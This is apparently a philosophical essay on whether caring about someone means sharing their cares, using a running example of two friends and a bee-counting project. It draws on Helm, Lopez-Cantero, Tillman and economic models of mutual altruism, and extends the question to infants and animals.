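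Koltonski expects the two approaches to be close, because realising one's ends is a large part of well-being. He is right about most of what goes on between Mara and Jonas. She will hold the ladder whichever view she accepts. The two approaches still differ about the hillside, but this is compatible with the thesis, which is only that caring about Jonas consists partly in sharing his cares. Mara can share his care for the hillside colonies and also care about how his life is going. She can spend some Saturdays counting bees in the rain and tell him on the drive home that he looks terrible and should take August off.

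That answer also has a drawback, since it gives Mara no rule for deciding which concern comes first. A plausible starting point is that she and Jonas should each decide how to spend their own Saturdays. Mara may tell Jonas what she thinks, and may refuse to come every week. But she shouldn't lose the records on purpose to make him give up, even if he would be happier for it.

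## Cares that are harmful, wrong or opposed to one's own

Jonas loses sleep and money because of the hillside bees, but he and Mara both think the work is worth doing. People also care about things their friends can't support at all, such as a drug that is killing them, a cause that hurts others, or the wrong side in an election. If caring about someone meant sharing all their cares, an addict's friends would have to want him to get his drug.

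### A care that damages the person who has it

Lopez-Cantero takes an example from interviews with the musician Pete Doherty, who called drugs an intrinsic part of his existence and compared them to a brother. Doherty has since given up drugs and taken back what he said, so she treats the singer in her example as fictional.

Drugs are among the singer's values in Helm's sense, and not just something he craves, because they are part of the life he thinks is worth living. Helm doesn't require a person's values to be good by anyone else's standard. Helm also writes that when his wife is proud or ashamed of herself, he ought to feel the same for her sake. Together, these claims seem to imply that someone who loves the singer ought to be glad when he is happily taking drugs.

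According to Athanassoulis's review of *Love, Friendship & the Self*, Helm thinks we don't have to share cares that are detrimental to the person who has them. In passages that Lopez-Cantero quotes, Helm goes further and says he ought not to be proud of someone for upholding abhorrent values. If someone he loves is about to do something he considers "prohibited not just for myself but for anyone", he ought to object. If they do it anyway, he ought to be ashamed of them, even if they feel no shame themselves.

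Lopez-Cantero thinks this contradicts the rest of the theory. If promoting the singer's well-being means promoting the life he values, his friends have nothing to object to. She argues that Helm must give up one of three claims: that well-being need not meet a universal standard, that lovers must object to values that fail such a standard, or that caring about a person involves sharing his values. She would drop the last two. She thinks the singer's girlfriend and manager love him in spite of the drugs.

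The contradiction largely disappears if a person's values are only part of his well-being. Helm says that well-being is more than physical and psychological health, which implies that health is part of it. So the singer can live up to his values and still be ruining himself. He also has other values. He told an interviewer that part of him would like to be clean so that he could feel things, and that people in his life deserved better. A friend who objects to the drugs can therefore appeal to things the singer himself cares about.

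But Lopez-Cantero is right that the words "for anyone" bring in a standard that doesn't come from the singer. Suppose he had no regrets and wanted nothing except drugs. His friends could then object only by holding that some lives are bad for the people who live them, however much those people value their lives. Most of us believe this, but it means Helm can't explain well-being by a person's values alone.

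In *Love In Spite Of*, Matthes describes the problem as a conflict between wanting people to love us for who we are and wanting them to be concerned for our well-being. They can't fully do both if part of who we are is bad for us. It would be callous, for example, to love a friend because he is "kind, funny, and completely lacking in self-esteem". Matthes thinks love that falls short in one of these ways is still love, though incomplete in that respect, and that it is sometimes better incomplete.

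### Who decides that a care is harmful?

If Mara could stop sharing any care she judged bad for Jonas, she could stop caring about the bees by deciding that he needed more sleep. The thesis that caring about Jonas for his own sake involves sharing his cares would then require almost nothing of her.

Helm writes that judging another person's well-being wholly by one's own values would be "inadequately sensitive to his identity as this person" and to his autonomy. In a review of *Love, Friendship, & the Self*, Stonestreet quotes Helm as saying that commitment to a person includes commitment to the proper exercise of the capacities that make him a person, and autonomy is one of them. So Mara has to distinguish a life that she wouldn't want from one that would be bad for anybody. People often confuse the two. Matthes discusses disabilities that others regard as bad for a person but that are part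 of how he values himself, and argues that those who love him should embrace this part of him.

Suppose Jonas becomes allergic to bee stings. His doctor warns him that the next one could kill him, but he goes on opening the hives. Mara can understand the danger as well as he can, but it is harder for her to judge whether the bees are worth the risk, because that depends partly on what his life would be like without them. She can tell him he is being an idiot, and remind him of his brother and of the hillside colonies he wants to see through. These reminders appeal to his own cares, so he can weigh them for himself.

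Paternalism towards an adult means interfering with his choices for his own good and against his will. Mara would be acting paternalistically if she sold Jonas's hives while he was away. Helm's limit implies that she need not share a harmful care and should object to it, but it doesn't permit her to sell the hives. To justify the sale, she would need a further argument, for example that Jonas was too ill to understand the risk.

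Mara can still be paternalistic in a less obvious way if she agrees with everything Jonas says about the bees but privately regards them as a problem to manage, and keeps leaving leaflets about cello lessons on his desk. Tillman quotes Ebels-Duggan's warning against humouring a partner as one would a child in a game. Mara would treat Jonas with more respect if she refused to help and told him why.

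Mara may not have to stop sharing Jonas's care for the bees. The stings threaten him, but the bees' survival doesn't, so she can want the colonies to live and still be frightened every time he lifts a lid. Matthes similarly distinguishes a disability from the harm it can cause. When the danger comes only from how someone pursues a care, his friends can share the care and argue about the method. Mara could insist that Jonas wear a thicker suit and never open the hives alone. The singer's friends don't have this option, because the drug itself harms him.

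### A care that wrongs other people

Suppose Jonas becomes convinced that a farmer's spraying is killing bees. He joins a group that at first writes letters but later plans to burn down the farmer's barn, and he comes to want the farmer ruined. This does Jonas no obvious harm, and he is sleeping better than he has for years. Helm's limit concerns Jonas's well-being, so it isn't clear that it applies here.

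It would apply if doing wrong were always bad for the wrongdoer. Matthes assumes something like this about an otherwise lovable uncle who is proud of being racist. The uncle's racism is bad for other people, but presumably it also prevents him from flourishing. On this view, we should love him in spite of his racism and not count it among our reasons for loving him. The assumption may be true, but Mara shouldn't need it, since her main reason for not wanting the barn to burn is the farmer.

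Kant's proviso that the ends we adopt from others must not be immoral fits this case better. It means Mara has no duty to help Jonas burn the barn, but it doesn't settle whether her care for him gives her any reason to help. Perhaps it does, and morality forbids her to act on that reason. Or perhaps caring about someone never gives us a reason to help him do wrong.

Ebels-Duggan leaves room for the first answer. In another passage that Tillman quotes, she allows that love may give us some reason to promote even an impermissible end, although our reason not to take part always overrides it. Koltonski's argument points towards the second answer. He discusses the joke that friends help you move house, while good friends help you move a corpse. If you have committed a murder, he argues, your friend can refuse to help you hide the body without betraying the friendship, because friends care about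 each other, and you can't properly care about someone while making him an accomplice to murder. This explains why Mara could refuse if Jonas asked for her help. But if he asked nothing of her, and kept her out of the plot to protect her, it would still be disturbing if she hoped, for his sake, that the barn would burn.

The proviso must therefore limit what a carer may feel as well as what she may do. If it applied only to actions, Mara could not be blamed for feeling disappointed for Jonas when the matches turned out to be damp, as long as she had done nothing to help him.

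The definition of caring about someone can't require that the shared cares be good, because people do share the wicked causes of those they love. The wife of a secret policeman may have no interest in politics and still be proud of every arrest he makes, because his work means so much to him. She does care about him, though she ought not to share his care for this work.

So the proviso is best understood as a limit on which cares we are called on to share when we care about someone. Mara could come to want the barn burnt for Jonas's sake, but she doesn't fail him as a friend if she never does. Things matter to the farmer too, and Mara's concern for Jonas doesn't change that.

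Koltonski's argument for sometimes deferring to a friend also covers some reasonable disagreements about what is permissible. Suppose Jonas only wants to cross the farmer's field at night to take soil samples, which he thinks is permissible and Mara thinks is wrong. On Koltonski's view, she might have a duty to hold the torch for him. The difficulty is that if Jonas is mistaken, they wrong the farmer, who never agreed that their friendship could determine who walks on his land.

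### Friends on opposite sides

Suppose instead that Mara and Jonas work for rival candidates for the county council, neither of whom is evil. Lopez-Cantero discusses a real example, the journalist Lucy Mangan, a Labour supporter who has written about living with her Conservative husband. Among other things, she would like to give money to people begging in the street without him rolling his eyes.

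Lopez-Cantero argues that Helm can't account for this marriage. Helm can't say that Mangan ought to object to her husband's politics, because he couldn't call voting Conservative prohibited for anyone. So it seems he must say that she should be joyful for her husband's sake when the Conservatives win. But her own values commit her to being sad, and Lopez-Cantero thinks that requiring joy would threaten her autonomy.

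Helm could reply that Mara's two feelings differ in focus. If Jonas's candidate wins, she can be miserable about the council and pleased for Jonas, just as a chess player can be sorry to lose a final and glad that her sister won it. Valuing something for another person's sake doesn't mean endorsing it. Stonestreet points out that respect also leaves room to disagree with someone about what he ought to value for his own sake.

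This reply works better for feelings than for actions, since Mara has only one vote. It also works better when less is at stake. If Jonas's candidate is going to close the hospital that treats her father, she may not be able to feel glad for Jonas at all.

Even then, Mara can care whether Jonas upholds his values, which doesn't depend on whether his side wins. She can be proud of him for knocking on doors in the sleet, and ashamed of him if he delivers leaflets that he knows are false. Mangan could also be proud of her husband for defending his views at a table full of her friends. So Lopez-Cantero is right that Mangan needn't rejoice at a Conservative victory, and Helm's claim that he ought to share his wife's feelings needs an exception for causes he opposes. But Lopez-Cantero's example doesn't show that people on opposite sides can share nothing of each other's political lives.

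Tillman argues that even ideal love doesn't require shared personal values, partly from examples of couples who disagree deeply. One is the long marriage of the political consultants James Carville, a Democrat, and Mary Matalin, a Republican. Another is an imaginary couple, Puck and Sasha. Puck organises protests that Sasha considers a waste of time, and she is reluctant even to drive him to them. She plays poker professionally, which he thinks perpetuates class problems. They share only ends internal to their relationship, such as keeping it going and leaving each other free.

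Tillman calls this ideal "intimate independence" and distinguishes it from indifference. In the first version of another example, Ian thinks his partner Isa can do what she likes because none of it has anything to do with him. Tillman considers this attitude harmful to love. In the second version, Ian understands why Isa's projects matter to her and thinks something would be wrong if she had to give them up for the sake of their love.

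The second Ian shares Isa's cares more than Tillman's description suggests. He would mind, for her sake, if she lost her projects, and that is a modest way of sharing her cares even if he would never pursue them himself. Similarly, if the police broke up the protest Puck had planned for a year and Sasha felt nothing about it, it would be hard to call their independence intimate. The couples are better evidence against the stronger view that lovers must adopt each other's values or at least presume that they are sound.

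### A care one finds pointless

Lopez-Cantero also describes couples who disagree about things that hardly seem worth opposing. Lydia supports Manchester United, and Mema hates football. Mema knows that matches help Lydia release tension and give her a sense of belonging, but she isn't happy when the club wins. They might agree that Lydia will go to matches on alternate weeks and go hiking with Mema on the other Sundays, although Lydia doesn't care about hiking. Lopez-Cantero expects Helm to call this a defective kind of love. She replies that partners' values often conflict, and that they negotiate out of love.

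The negotiation is some evidence that Mema shares Lydia's care. She could have told Lydia to release her tension at a gym. Instead she accepts football every other week, letting it take up some of their time because Lydia cares about it. She still doesn't fully share the care if she would feel only relief when Lydia lost her season ticket. But Helm can accept this, because he doesn't require lovers to share every value.

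Indifference to a loved one's care is more serious when that care is central to their life. Tillman reports Ebels-Duggan's example of someone who falls in love with a birdwatcher but has no interest in birds. This may not matter if the birdwatcher is a dabbler. If she is a professional, her partner is indifferent to a large part of her life, and risks condescending to her by playing along. Ebels-Duggan thinks we should presume that the people we love have chosen well, unless we have good reason to think otherwise. Tillman denies that love requires even this. The presumption seems reasonable while Mara knows little about what Jonas is doing, but she may have to give it up once she has heard him out.

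Mara finds bees boring, which is different from finding them pointless. Suppose Jonas had instead spent twenty years writing down the registration numbers of passing caravans. She might listen to his reasons and still see no point in it. But if he left the notebooks on a train, she could be miserable for him and spend an afternoon ringing lost-property offices. So she can share a care without finding its object worthwhile. She can't honestly admire the notebooks, though, and she would do better to tell him so than to pretend.

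### Sharing less than the whole care

If Mara can't share one of Jonas's cares, she can still respond to it in weaker ways. Suppose the police arrive before anyone sets fire to the barn, the group breaks up, and Jonas is crushed.

Mara may regret Jonas's disappointment while being very glad that the barn is still standing. Her regret is kind and shows concern for him, but it hardly counts as sharing his cause, because it responds to how he feels and not to what he cared about. If she only ever responded to his feelings, she would be like the pleaser.

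She may also have helped Jonas pursue his goal without wanting it herself. When the group was only writing letters, she drove him to meetings because it was raining and he had no car. She partly shared his care, because she acted for his sake, but she had no feelings about whether the letters succeeded. Once the group was planning to set a fire, driving him to a meeting would have made her an accomplice, whatever she felt about it. So this kind of help suits cares that we mildly oppose or find pointless, but not cares that involve wronging other people.

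Mara might instead hope that Jonas will change. She follows what he says about the farmer, dreads the next meeting, and argues with him in the car. She does this for Jonas's sake as well as the farmer's, but she doesn't share his care, because she wants it to end. She still takes it seriously, unlike someone who merely waits for the phase to pass. Tillman gives the example of loving a white supremacist brother while wishing that he weren't racist. We can try to understand how he came to hold such views without condoning them.

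Mara can come closest to Jonas by sharing the care beneath his harmful one. He joined the group because he was afraid for his bees, and she has worried about them for years. She can read the research on the spray with him, help him write to the council, and ask the farmer to warn beekeepers before spraying. She then fully shares his care for the bees, but not his wish to see the farmer ruined.

People are tempted to invent a deeper care for a friend so they can think better of him. Mara can check by seeing how Jonas reacts if the farmer agrees to stop using the spray. If he is delighted, the bees were what mattered to him. If he is annoyed at losing his enemy, she has probably been sharing a care that he no longer has.

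She could then turn to the other things in his life, such as his brother or the footpath. A mother whose son has become a fanatic may not be able to do even that, because he may have stopped caring about anything except the cause. She can't share any of his present cares, but she may still be ready to share others if they return. If he rang one evening and asked how the dog was, she would be overjoyed and tell him everything the vet had said.

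## When two agents care about each other

Jonas also cares about Mara, and if the thesis is right, that partly means sharing her cares for her sake. Mara cares about her elderly father and about a trip to Japan she is saving for, so Jonas asks how the hospital appointment went and sends her articles about Kyoto. She also cares about Jonas. To share that care, he has to take an interest in himself for her sake, as he does when he buys a thicker bee suit because she worries. Mara can then care about his doing that, Jonas can share that care too, and it seems this could continue indefinitely.

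The problem gets worse without the father, the trip and the bees. Suppose Mara cares only about whatever Jonas cares about, and he cares only about whatever she cares about. To find out what matters to Mara, we have to find out what matters to Jonas, which depends on what matters to Mara. It seems nothing matters to either of them.

Jonathan Seglow's handbook chapter *Altruism* concludes that a world of perfect altruists is logically impossible, because everyone would be concerned only with other people's preferences and nobody would have any of their own. Seglow pictures two altruists on a bus, each insisting that the other take the last seat. These two are better off than Mara and Jonas in the extreme case, because one may have more tired legs than the other, which gives each something to be concerned about even if neither wants to sit down. The puzzle is about concern for what matters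 to people, since two people who care only about each other could still keep each other warm and fed.

### Putting numbers on mutual concern

Economists have worked out when a circle like this has a definite answer. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) studies people whose utility (a number for how well off they are) depends partly on their own consumption and partly on other people's utility. Here, we can replace consumption with how well a person's own concerns are going.

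Let u_a be how things are going with Mara's father and her trip, and u_b how they are going with Jonas's bees and his brother. U_a and U_b are how well each of them is doing overall. The number α is how much Jonas's overall state counts for Mara, and β is how much hers counts for him. In the simplest version,

U_a = u_a + αU_b

U_b = u_b + βU_a

Each total depends on the other, but we can get rid of the circle by putting the second equation into the first:

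U_a = u_a + α(u_b + βU_a)

(1 − αβ)U_a = u_a + αu_b

U_a = (u_a + αu_b) / (1 − αβ)

Similarly, U_b = (u_b + βu_a) / (1 − αβ). The right-hand side now contains only the two people's own concerns and the strength of their care.

Suppose Mara's own concerns are going well, at 10, and Jonas has had a poor year with the bees, at 4. Each gives the other's state half weight, so α = β = 0.5. Then U_a = (10 + 2) / 0.75 = 16, and U_b = (4 + 5) / 0.75 = 12. These values satisfy the original equations, since 10 plus half of 12 is 16, and 4 plus half of 16 is 12.

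Mara's 16 consists of 10 from her own concerns, 2 from Jonas's, and a series of echoes. Her good year is worth 5 to Jonas because he cares about her, and half of that comes back to her as 2.5. Each echo is a quarter of the one before, so the next is worth about 0.6. The 2 from Jonas's concerns echoes in the same way. The regress never stops, but the echoes add up to only 4.

According to Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, David Bell and Ralph Keeney argue that an altruist should count only what others get from their own outcomes, because otherwise the same benefit counts more than once. On that view, Mara's total would be 12. Simon and colleagues prefer to count everything that contributes to the other person's state, including that person's altruism, and they show that the circular dependence can still be resolved in most cases.

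For two people and equations this simple, the dispute doesn't affect what Mara should choose. The echoes multiply her total by the same factor in every outcome, so they never change which outcome she prefers. With or without them, she would give something up for Jonas if his own concerns gained more than twice what hers lost.

Double counting does cause mistakes when people add up their benefits. Suppose a van costs £10,000. Mara and Jonas would each pay £4,000 for their own use and another £2,000 for the pleasure of seeing the other use it. That comes to £12,000 between them, so it looks as if they should buy the van. But if they split the price, each pays £5,000 when their own use is worth only £4,000 to them. Each is worse off in their own concerns and sorry that the other is too. The total included each person's pleasure in the other's use of the van, but not their regret at what the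 other had to pay.

### Too little to share, and too much care

The table shows what the equations give when Mara and Jonas care about each other equally.

| Weight each gives the other | Their own concerns (Mara, Jonas) | Overall (Mara, Jonas) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 and 4 | 16 and 12 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 4 | about 2.7 and 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 10 and 4 | No solution |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Any number, the same for both |
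| 2 | 10 and 4 | −6 and −8 |

If neither agent has any concerns of their own, both totals are zero, meaning that nothing is going well or badly for them. This is the same puzzle, expressed in numbers. Caring more doesn't change the result until the weights are so high that the equations no longer give a definite answer. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) discuss a different equation, in which each person's happiness is the square root of the other's. It has two solutions, with both people at 0 or both at 1. So two people who love each other could both be happy or both be unhappy, and nothing else in their lives would determine which.

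When α times β is exactly 1, the echoes never shrink. The full benefit of Mara's good year comes back to her on every round, so the total grows without limit. When the product is more than 1, the echoes grow. The equations still have a solution, but it is absurd, because in it both people do worse whenever something goes better for either of them. Ray and Vohra quote the economist David Pearce, who supposed that both weights were 2 and the first person lost one unit. The second would lose two units out of sympathy, the first would then lose four more, and so on. One weight can be above 1 without causing this, as long as the product stays below 1. A father can count his daughter's life for more than his own if she cares sufficiently less about him.

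Even well below that limit, more care can make things worse. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark pointed out in 1988 that someone who comes to love an unhappy partner more may share more of his unhappiness, and that seeing this may make him unhappier still. Suppose that during Jonas's depression his own concerns stand at −14 and Mara's at 10. If each gives half weight to the other's overall wellbeing, her total is 4 and his is −12. If her weight rises to 1 and his stays the same, her total falls to −8 and his to −18. The equations leave out that Mara could also help Jonas, for example by feeding his bees.

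The second row of the table shows that both agents have something to care about if just one of them has concerns of their own. Thomas Nagel made a similar point in a passage quoted in Schmidtz's *Reasons for Altruism*, where he called altruistic reasons "parasitic upon self-interested ones". Nagel meant that altruism directs us to facts about other people's lives that they already have reason to consider for themselves. "Self-interested" is too narrow, because Jonas keeps bees for the bees' sake, and another agent could share that care or a care for a third person. But people can share cares only if at least one of them has a care that isn't borrowed from the others.

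### What the numbers leave out

Bergstrom's earlier puzzle, *Love and Spaghetti* (1989), features a Romeo and Juliet who love spaghetti and each other. Meters on their stomachs register their happiness and are visible through their flimsy clothing. Romeo could learn from Juliet's meter that she is happier when he is, but not why. She might love him, or he might be easier to live with when he has eaten. Similarly, the equation U_a = u_a + αU_b can hold whether Mara cares about Jonas for his sake or needs him cheerful at work. Seglow notes that economics has trouble explaining people who care about others purely for the others' sake, with no reference to their own utility.

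The model also assumes that Mara's total depends on how Jonas is doing by his own standards, which economists call non-paternalistic altruism. In their sense, altruism is paternalistic if it aims at what someone gets and ignores what he prefers. Suppose Mara orders pizza for them both. If she is non-paternalistic, she orders the one Jonas likes, and if she is paternalistic, she orders the one with spinach because she thinks he needs iron. Ordering the spinach pizza doesn't force anything on him, so economists use "paternalistic" to cover more than the interference philosophers usually mean by it.

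The circle appears only when people care about each other's point of view, so paternalistic concern doesn't produce it. If all Mara wants for Jonas is that he eat spinach, whether she gets what she wants depends on his dinner, not on how happy he is about her father. Sharing Jonas's cares is closer to non-paternalistic altruism, but Mara can share them and still want him to eat spinach because she thinks he needs iron.

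Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) raises a more basic objection to representing all of someone's concern for others with a single number. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to help stop it, that is commitment.

Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. The second boy is right if the first would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because then the first would have been happy to see him enjoy the large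 one. The first boy's annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple because he thought he ought to.

Sen regards sympathy as egoistic in a way, since a sympathetic person still acts on her own preferences. Schmidtz rightly disagrees, because acting on your own preferences isn't necessarily selfish. Mara's drive wasn't selfish just because she wanted to fetch the queen bee. But Sen is right that people sometimes knowingly leave themselves worse off for others, as in the self-sacrifice Overvold discussed. This is hard to describe in a model where everything Mara cares about adds to her own total.

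Sharing a care doesn't quite match either sympathy or commitment as Sen describes them. Mara is pained when the hives die, as in sympathy, but she isn't trying to relieve her own pain, and she might help even if it left her worse off overall. If she acted from commitment alone, without the feeling, she would be more like Smith, who visited the hospital because he thought he should.

### The person who has only someone else's cares

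The second row of the table describes someone who has no concerns of her own, only a share of another person's. Thomas Hill called such a woman the Deferential Wife in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. When he gets a better job in another city, she moves there gladly and considers the friends she is leaving unimportant by comparison. She tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy, and proud of how well she serves him.

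Hill objects that she fails to appreciate that she has the same moral standing as her husband. A woman who understood this and still chose to put her husband's career first need not be servile. Jean Hampton's *Selflessness and the Loss of Self* (1993) argues that we are too quick to admire people who give themselves up for others. Hampton thinks care for others has moral worth only if the person giving it also takes her own needs seriously and has developed a self from which to give. Schmidtz describes a lesser version of this failure, in which someone takes up work that bores him because other people need it done, and so responds to them "at the cost of becoming unresponsive to yourself".

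There is also a prudential worry. Schmidtz argues that people who care only about themselves have too little to live for, and that we have reason to take on new concerns and let them become ends in themselves. This is usually an argument for caring about others, but it also applies to the wife, because everything she lives for depends on one man. If he left, she would have nothing else to live for. Schmidtz thinks that even concern for oneself has to be maintained, and she has neglected hers.

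A friend can easily care about the wife as an agent. Things matter to her, even if they all concern her husband, so the friend can hope for her sake that his dinner party goes well. It is much harder for the husband, because the cares he would have to share are all about him. He could apparently satisfy the thesis by enjoying his promotion and being glad, for her sake, that he got it, which a selfish man could do without changing his life at all.

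I don't think this refutes the thesis, but it does show that sharing someone's existing cares is not enough.

Caring about her as a being to whom things matter also means caring about her ability to find things worthwhile. Hill says she tends not to form interests of her own, so she may still have a few. She had friends in the old city, and she may have liked living there. A husband who cared about her would remember those friends and ask whether she missed them. If she said she only wanted what he wanted, he shouldn't simply accept that answer, because it suits him so well.

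He also shouldn't pick a hobby for her and sign her up, since then she would be pursuing yet another of his wishes. The most he can do is leave her room for wishes of her own, by going to some of the parties alone, asking for her opinion before giving his, and waiting.

### Caring together

Two people who each have plenty of cares can still get in each other's way. Seglow describes a problem that the economist Kenneth Corts studied, in which a husband and wife each give up something valuable to buy the other a present. Suppose Mara spends the money she saved for a trip to Japan on new hives for Jonas, while he sells his bee colonies to buy her a plane ticket. She now has a ticket but no money for the trip, and he has hives but no bees. Each acted for the other's sake, but they would have done better to discuss their plans first.

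Helm thinks that people who care about each other can go beyond coordinating and form a plural agent, a group with cares of its own. According to Stonestreet's review of *Love, Friendship & the Self*, this happens when the members shift the focus of some of their cares from one another to the group. They then act for the group's sake as well as for each other's, and each can deliberate as "one of us". They also press one another to keep to what they jointly care about.

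Mara and Jonas might reach this point after a few years of Saturdays at the hillside apiary. At first she counts bees for his sake. Later she says "we lost nine colonies", and she is annoyed when he skips a week without telling her, because keeping the records is now something they do together. Bees may still bore her, but as one of the two people running the project, she wants it to succeed, and no longer only because she cares about Jonas. Unlike the lovers in union accounts, they keep their separate cares, so he still doesn't have to want to go to Japan.

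Caring together doesn't solve the original puzzle, because a plural agent also needs something to care about, as Mara and Jonas care about the hillside. A pair who jointly cared only about being a pair would be no better off than two people who cared only about each other's cares.

The joint concern can be narrow. Stonestreet gives the example of tennis buddies who only ever play, watch and discuss tennis. They can count as a plural agent if they think of themselves as a group with this purpose and feel bound by the group's interests. Helm can therefore treat Aristotle's friendships of pleasure and usefulness as real friendships, in which people care about each other for their own sakes but within a limited part of life.

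Stonestreet finds much of this persuasive but doubts that many friends go as far as Helm's account of love seems to require. Helm calls a group formed by people who love each other a plural person, and its members deliberate together about what kind of life is worth living. Stonestreet thinks such conscious deliberation is rare even in the closest relationships, so requiring it would make true friendship almost impossible. This is a fair objection to making plural personhood the standard for friendship, though it has less force against the example of the tennis buddies. Stonestreet also wonders about the opposite extreme, where someone loyal to the Bengali expatriates of Boston, most of whom she has never met, may feel like "one of us" without having much concern for any of them in particular.

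Butterfill (2025) points out in *Three strategies for shared intention* that you and a stranger who helps you lift your pushchair on to a bus are doing something together, but that plural subjects of Helm's kind would need far closer and longer-lasting ties. One alternative to Helm's account explains shared intention entirely through the connected attitudes of individuals. Another treats the group as a further subject with the individuals as its parts. Butterfill suggests that each approach may be right about different cases, partly because people can make a theory true of themselves by trying to live by it.

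This seems the best way to understand Helm's plural agents too. If Mara and Jonas think of the hillside as theirs and hold each other to it, there is little reason to insist that they are just two people with matching attitudes. Other friends never do this. Jonas has an old schoolfriend he sees twice a year. They have never decided anything together except where to have lunch, but they worry about each other's families, and one of them drove through the night when the other's mother died.

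## Caring about infants, animals and people with dementia

Jonas can tell Mara what matters to him and reconsider it when she argues with him. His brother's new baby and a dog can do neither, and Jonas may lose both abilities if he develops dementia. The thesis still applies to infants, animals and people with dementia if they are agents, because on Helm's definition an agent has to care about things but doesn't have to reflect on them. Caring about such a being should then involve sharing whatever cares it has, even if they are few, hard to recognise or in conflict with what it used to care about.

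### Infants

A three-week-old baby wants milk and warmth, but she probably doesn't care about anything yet, because a care lasts and connects one feeling with another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, infants lack even the "starting points" of decisions, so nobody can work out what she would choose from her own point of view. Anyone deciding for her has to rely on general goods, such as freedom from pain and the development of her abilities.

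If that is right, the baby isn't yet an agent and has no cares for her father to share. He can still care about her for her sake, because hunger is bad for her whatever he thinks of her. She may start to have cares within months. If she cries when her father leaves, and calms down when he returns but not when a stranger picks her up, her feelings are beginning to form a pattern focused on him. Wonderly, in *Early Relationships, Pathologies of Attachment, and the Capacity to Love*, denies that infants can love, but thinks their bonds with their caregivers can help us understand love.

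Frankfurt thinks parents' love for small children comes close to ideal love, but Helm thinks it is a different attitude from love of an adult, whose identity is often already settled. A toddler has no settled view of the kind of life worth living, so her father has to rely on his own view of what is good for her.

Helm thinks the father's view can give the child reasons of her own. Suppose she is four, leaves her toys on the floor and sees nothing wrong with it. Philosophers call a reason internal if it connects with something that already motivates the person, and external if it doesn't. A reason to be tidy seems external to this child, so it is hard to see how it could move her. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro suggests that adults can use rewards, punishments and explanations. But a child who tidies up for sweets may stop when the sweets run out, and an explanation helps only if she can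 follow it.

In a 2013 chapter on paternalistic love, Helm argues that this strategy overlooks the special role of a loving caregiver, whose idea of the child's well-being can shape the child's sense of herself. For example, the father is pleased for his daughter when she puts her toys away. Because she is close to him, she starts to see herself partly as he sees her, and a messy floor begins to bother her. Helm thinks reasons that arise in this way can bind and motivate a child even before she understands them. Since they depend on a relationship between two people, he thinks it matters little whether we call them internal or external.

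But at first this father is giving his daughter a care for tidiness, not sharing one she already has. If Mara worked on Jonas until he cared about whatever she thought was good for him, we would call it manipulation. A child could also learn from her father to hate the neighbours, and feel bound to hate them before she understood why, but it would be odd to say she had a good reason to. So the relationship may explain how a child comes to adopt a caregiver's reasons, but it can't by itself make them good reasons.

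The father can't avoid influencing his daughter, and she wouldn't be any freer if nobody encouraged her to care about anything. But he can respond to the cares she develops without his help. Suppose she becomes devoted to the snails behind the shed, and he finds them revolting. If he helps her find them a damp place in a hot week, he shares her care. If he gets rid of them because they don't suit the kind of girl he wants her to be, he puts his idea of her ahead of what matters to her. As she gets older, he should share her cares more and try less to shape them.

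He might defend the shaping by pointing out that she is now glad he taught her to be tidy. The philosopher Eva Kittay argues that good care needs "completion", meaning that the person receiving it at least implicitly endorses the good it does her. If so, good care can't be paternalistic. Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, argues that this way of separating care from paternalism has many problems. The tidy child illustrates one difficulty, since her gladness may result from the upbringing it is supposed to justify.

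### Animals

Owners often train dogs without considering what the dogs care about. In his essay for Big Questions Online, Helm points out that an owner's expectations can be arbitrary, so the owner can train a dog to do anything from useful work to stupid tricks. Yet Helm thinks animals clearly can care about each other and about us. One reader told him about a dog dying of bone cancer that still greeted the family warmly. Helm accepted this as an example of caring, though not of love in his sense.

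The essays on radical empathy argue for sharing animals' cares. They treat pleasure, desire and approval as different ways in which things can seem good to someone, and argue that there is no good reason to count only one of them. These attitudes are usually about something. If a farmer separates a cow from her calf, the cow's distress is about the calf's absence, so taking her point of view seriously means caring about her being with the calf. Drugging or fooling her would make her feel better without giving her what she cares about. As far as this distress goes, the best thing for her is to have the calf back. Similarly, a puppy that never gets to play misses out on play itself, not just the pleasure of it. If an animal cares about a companion's distress, we have a further reason to help the companion.

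This is the difference between the sharer and the pleaser, applied to beings that can't tell us what they care about, so we need evidence of what an animal's distress is about. If the cow kept calling until her own calf came back, and ignored other calves, that would suggest she cared about her calf. If any warm animal beside her settled her, she may only have wanted company.

The essays go further than the thesis by arguing that my attitudes aren't special just because they are mine, so I should take on everyone's attitudes impartially. The thesis only describes what caring about an agent involves, so a farmer could share his own cow's cares and still deny that he has to share those of every cow in the county.

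Nor should an owner share everything a dog wants. Some dogs will drink antifreeze, which tastes sweet and can kill them. The essays allow for some paternalism towards animals, partly because animals often act on mistaken beliefs. A mistaken belief would explain why we should stop a thirsty man from drinking petrol he thinks is water, since he doesn't want petrol for its own sake. But the dog may just want something sweet, in which case it isn't mistaken. A better reason to take the antifreeze away is that the dog also cares about its walks and its owner, and would lose both if it died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about people who have never been able to make their own decisions. Such a person may value something that would destroy much else she values, so whoever decides for her should protect the rest.

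Some pleasures don't seem to be about anything, which is a problem for the essays' view that we should care about the objects of a being's attitudes. A runner's high comes from chemicals the body releases during a run, and the runner may not be enjoying any particular feature of the run. Drugs and direct brain stimulation can have similar effects. On the essays' view, a pleasure without an object gives us nothing to care about. The essays accept this, but add that someone who wants to feel euphoric has a desire whose object is euphoria, and that this desire does count. If a being had such a pleasure and no attitude towards it, the essays suggest, it would tell us, if it could, that the pleasure didn't matter to it.

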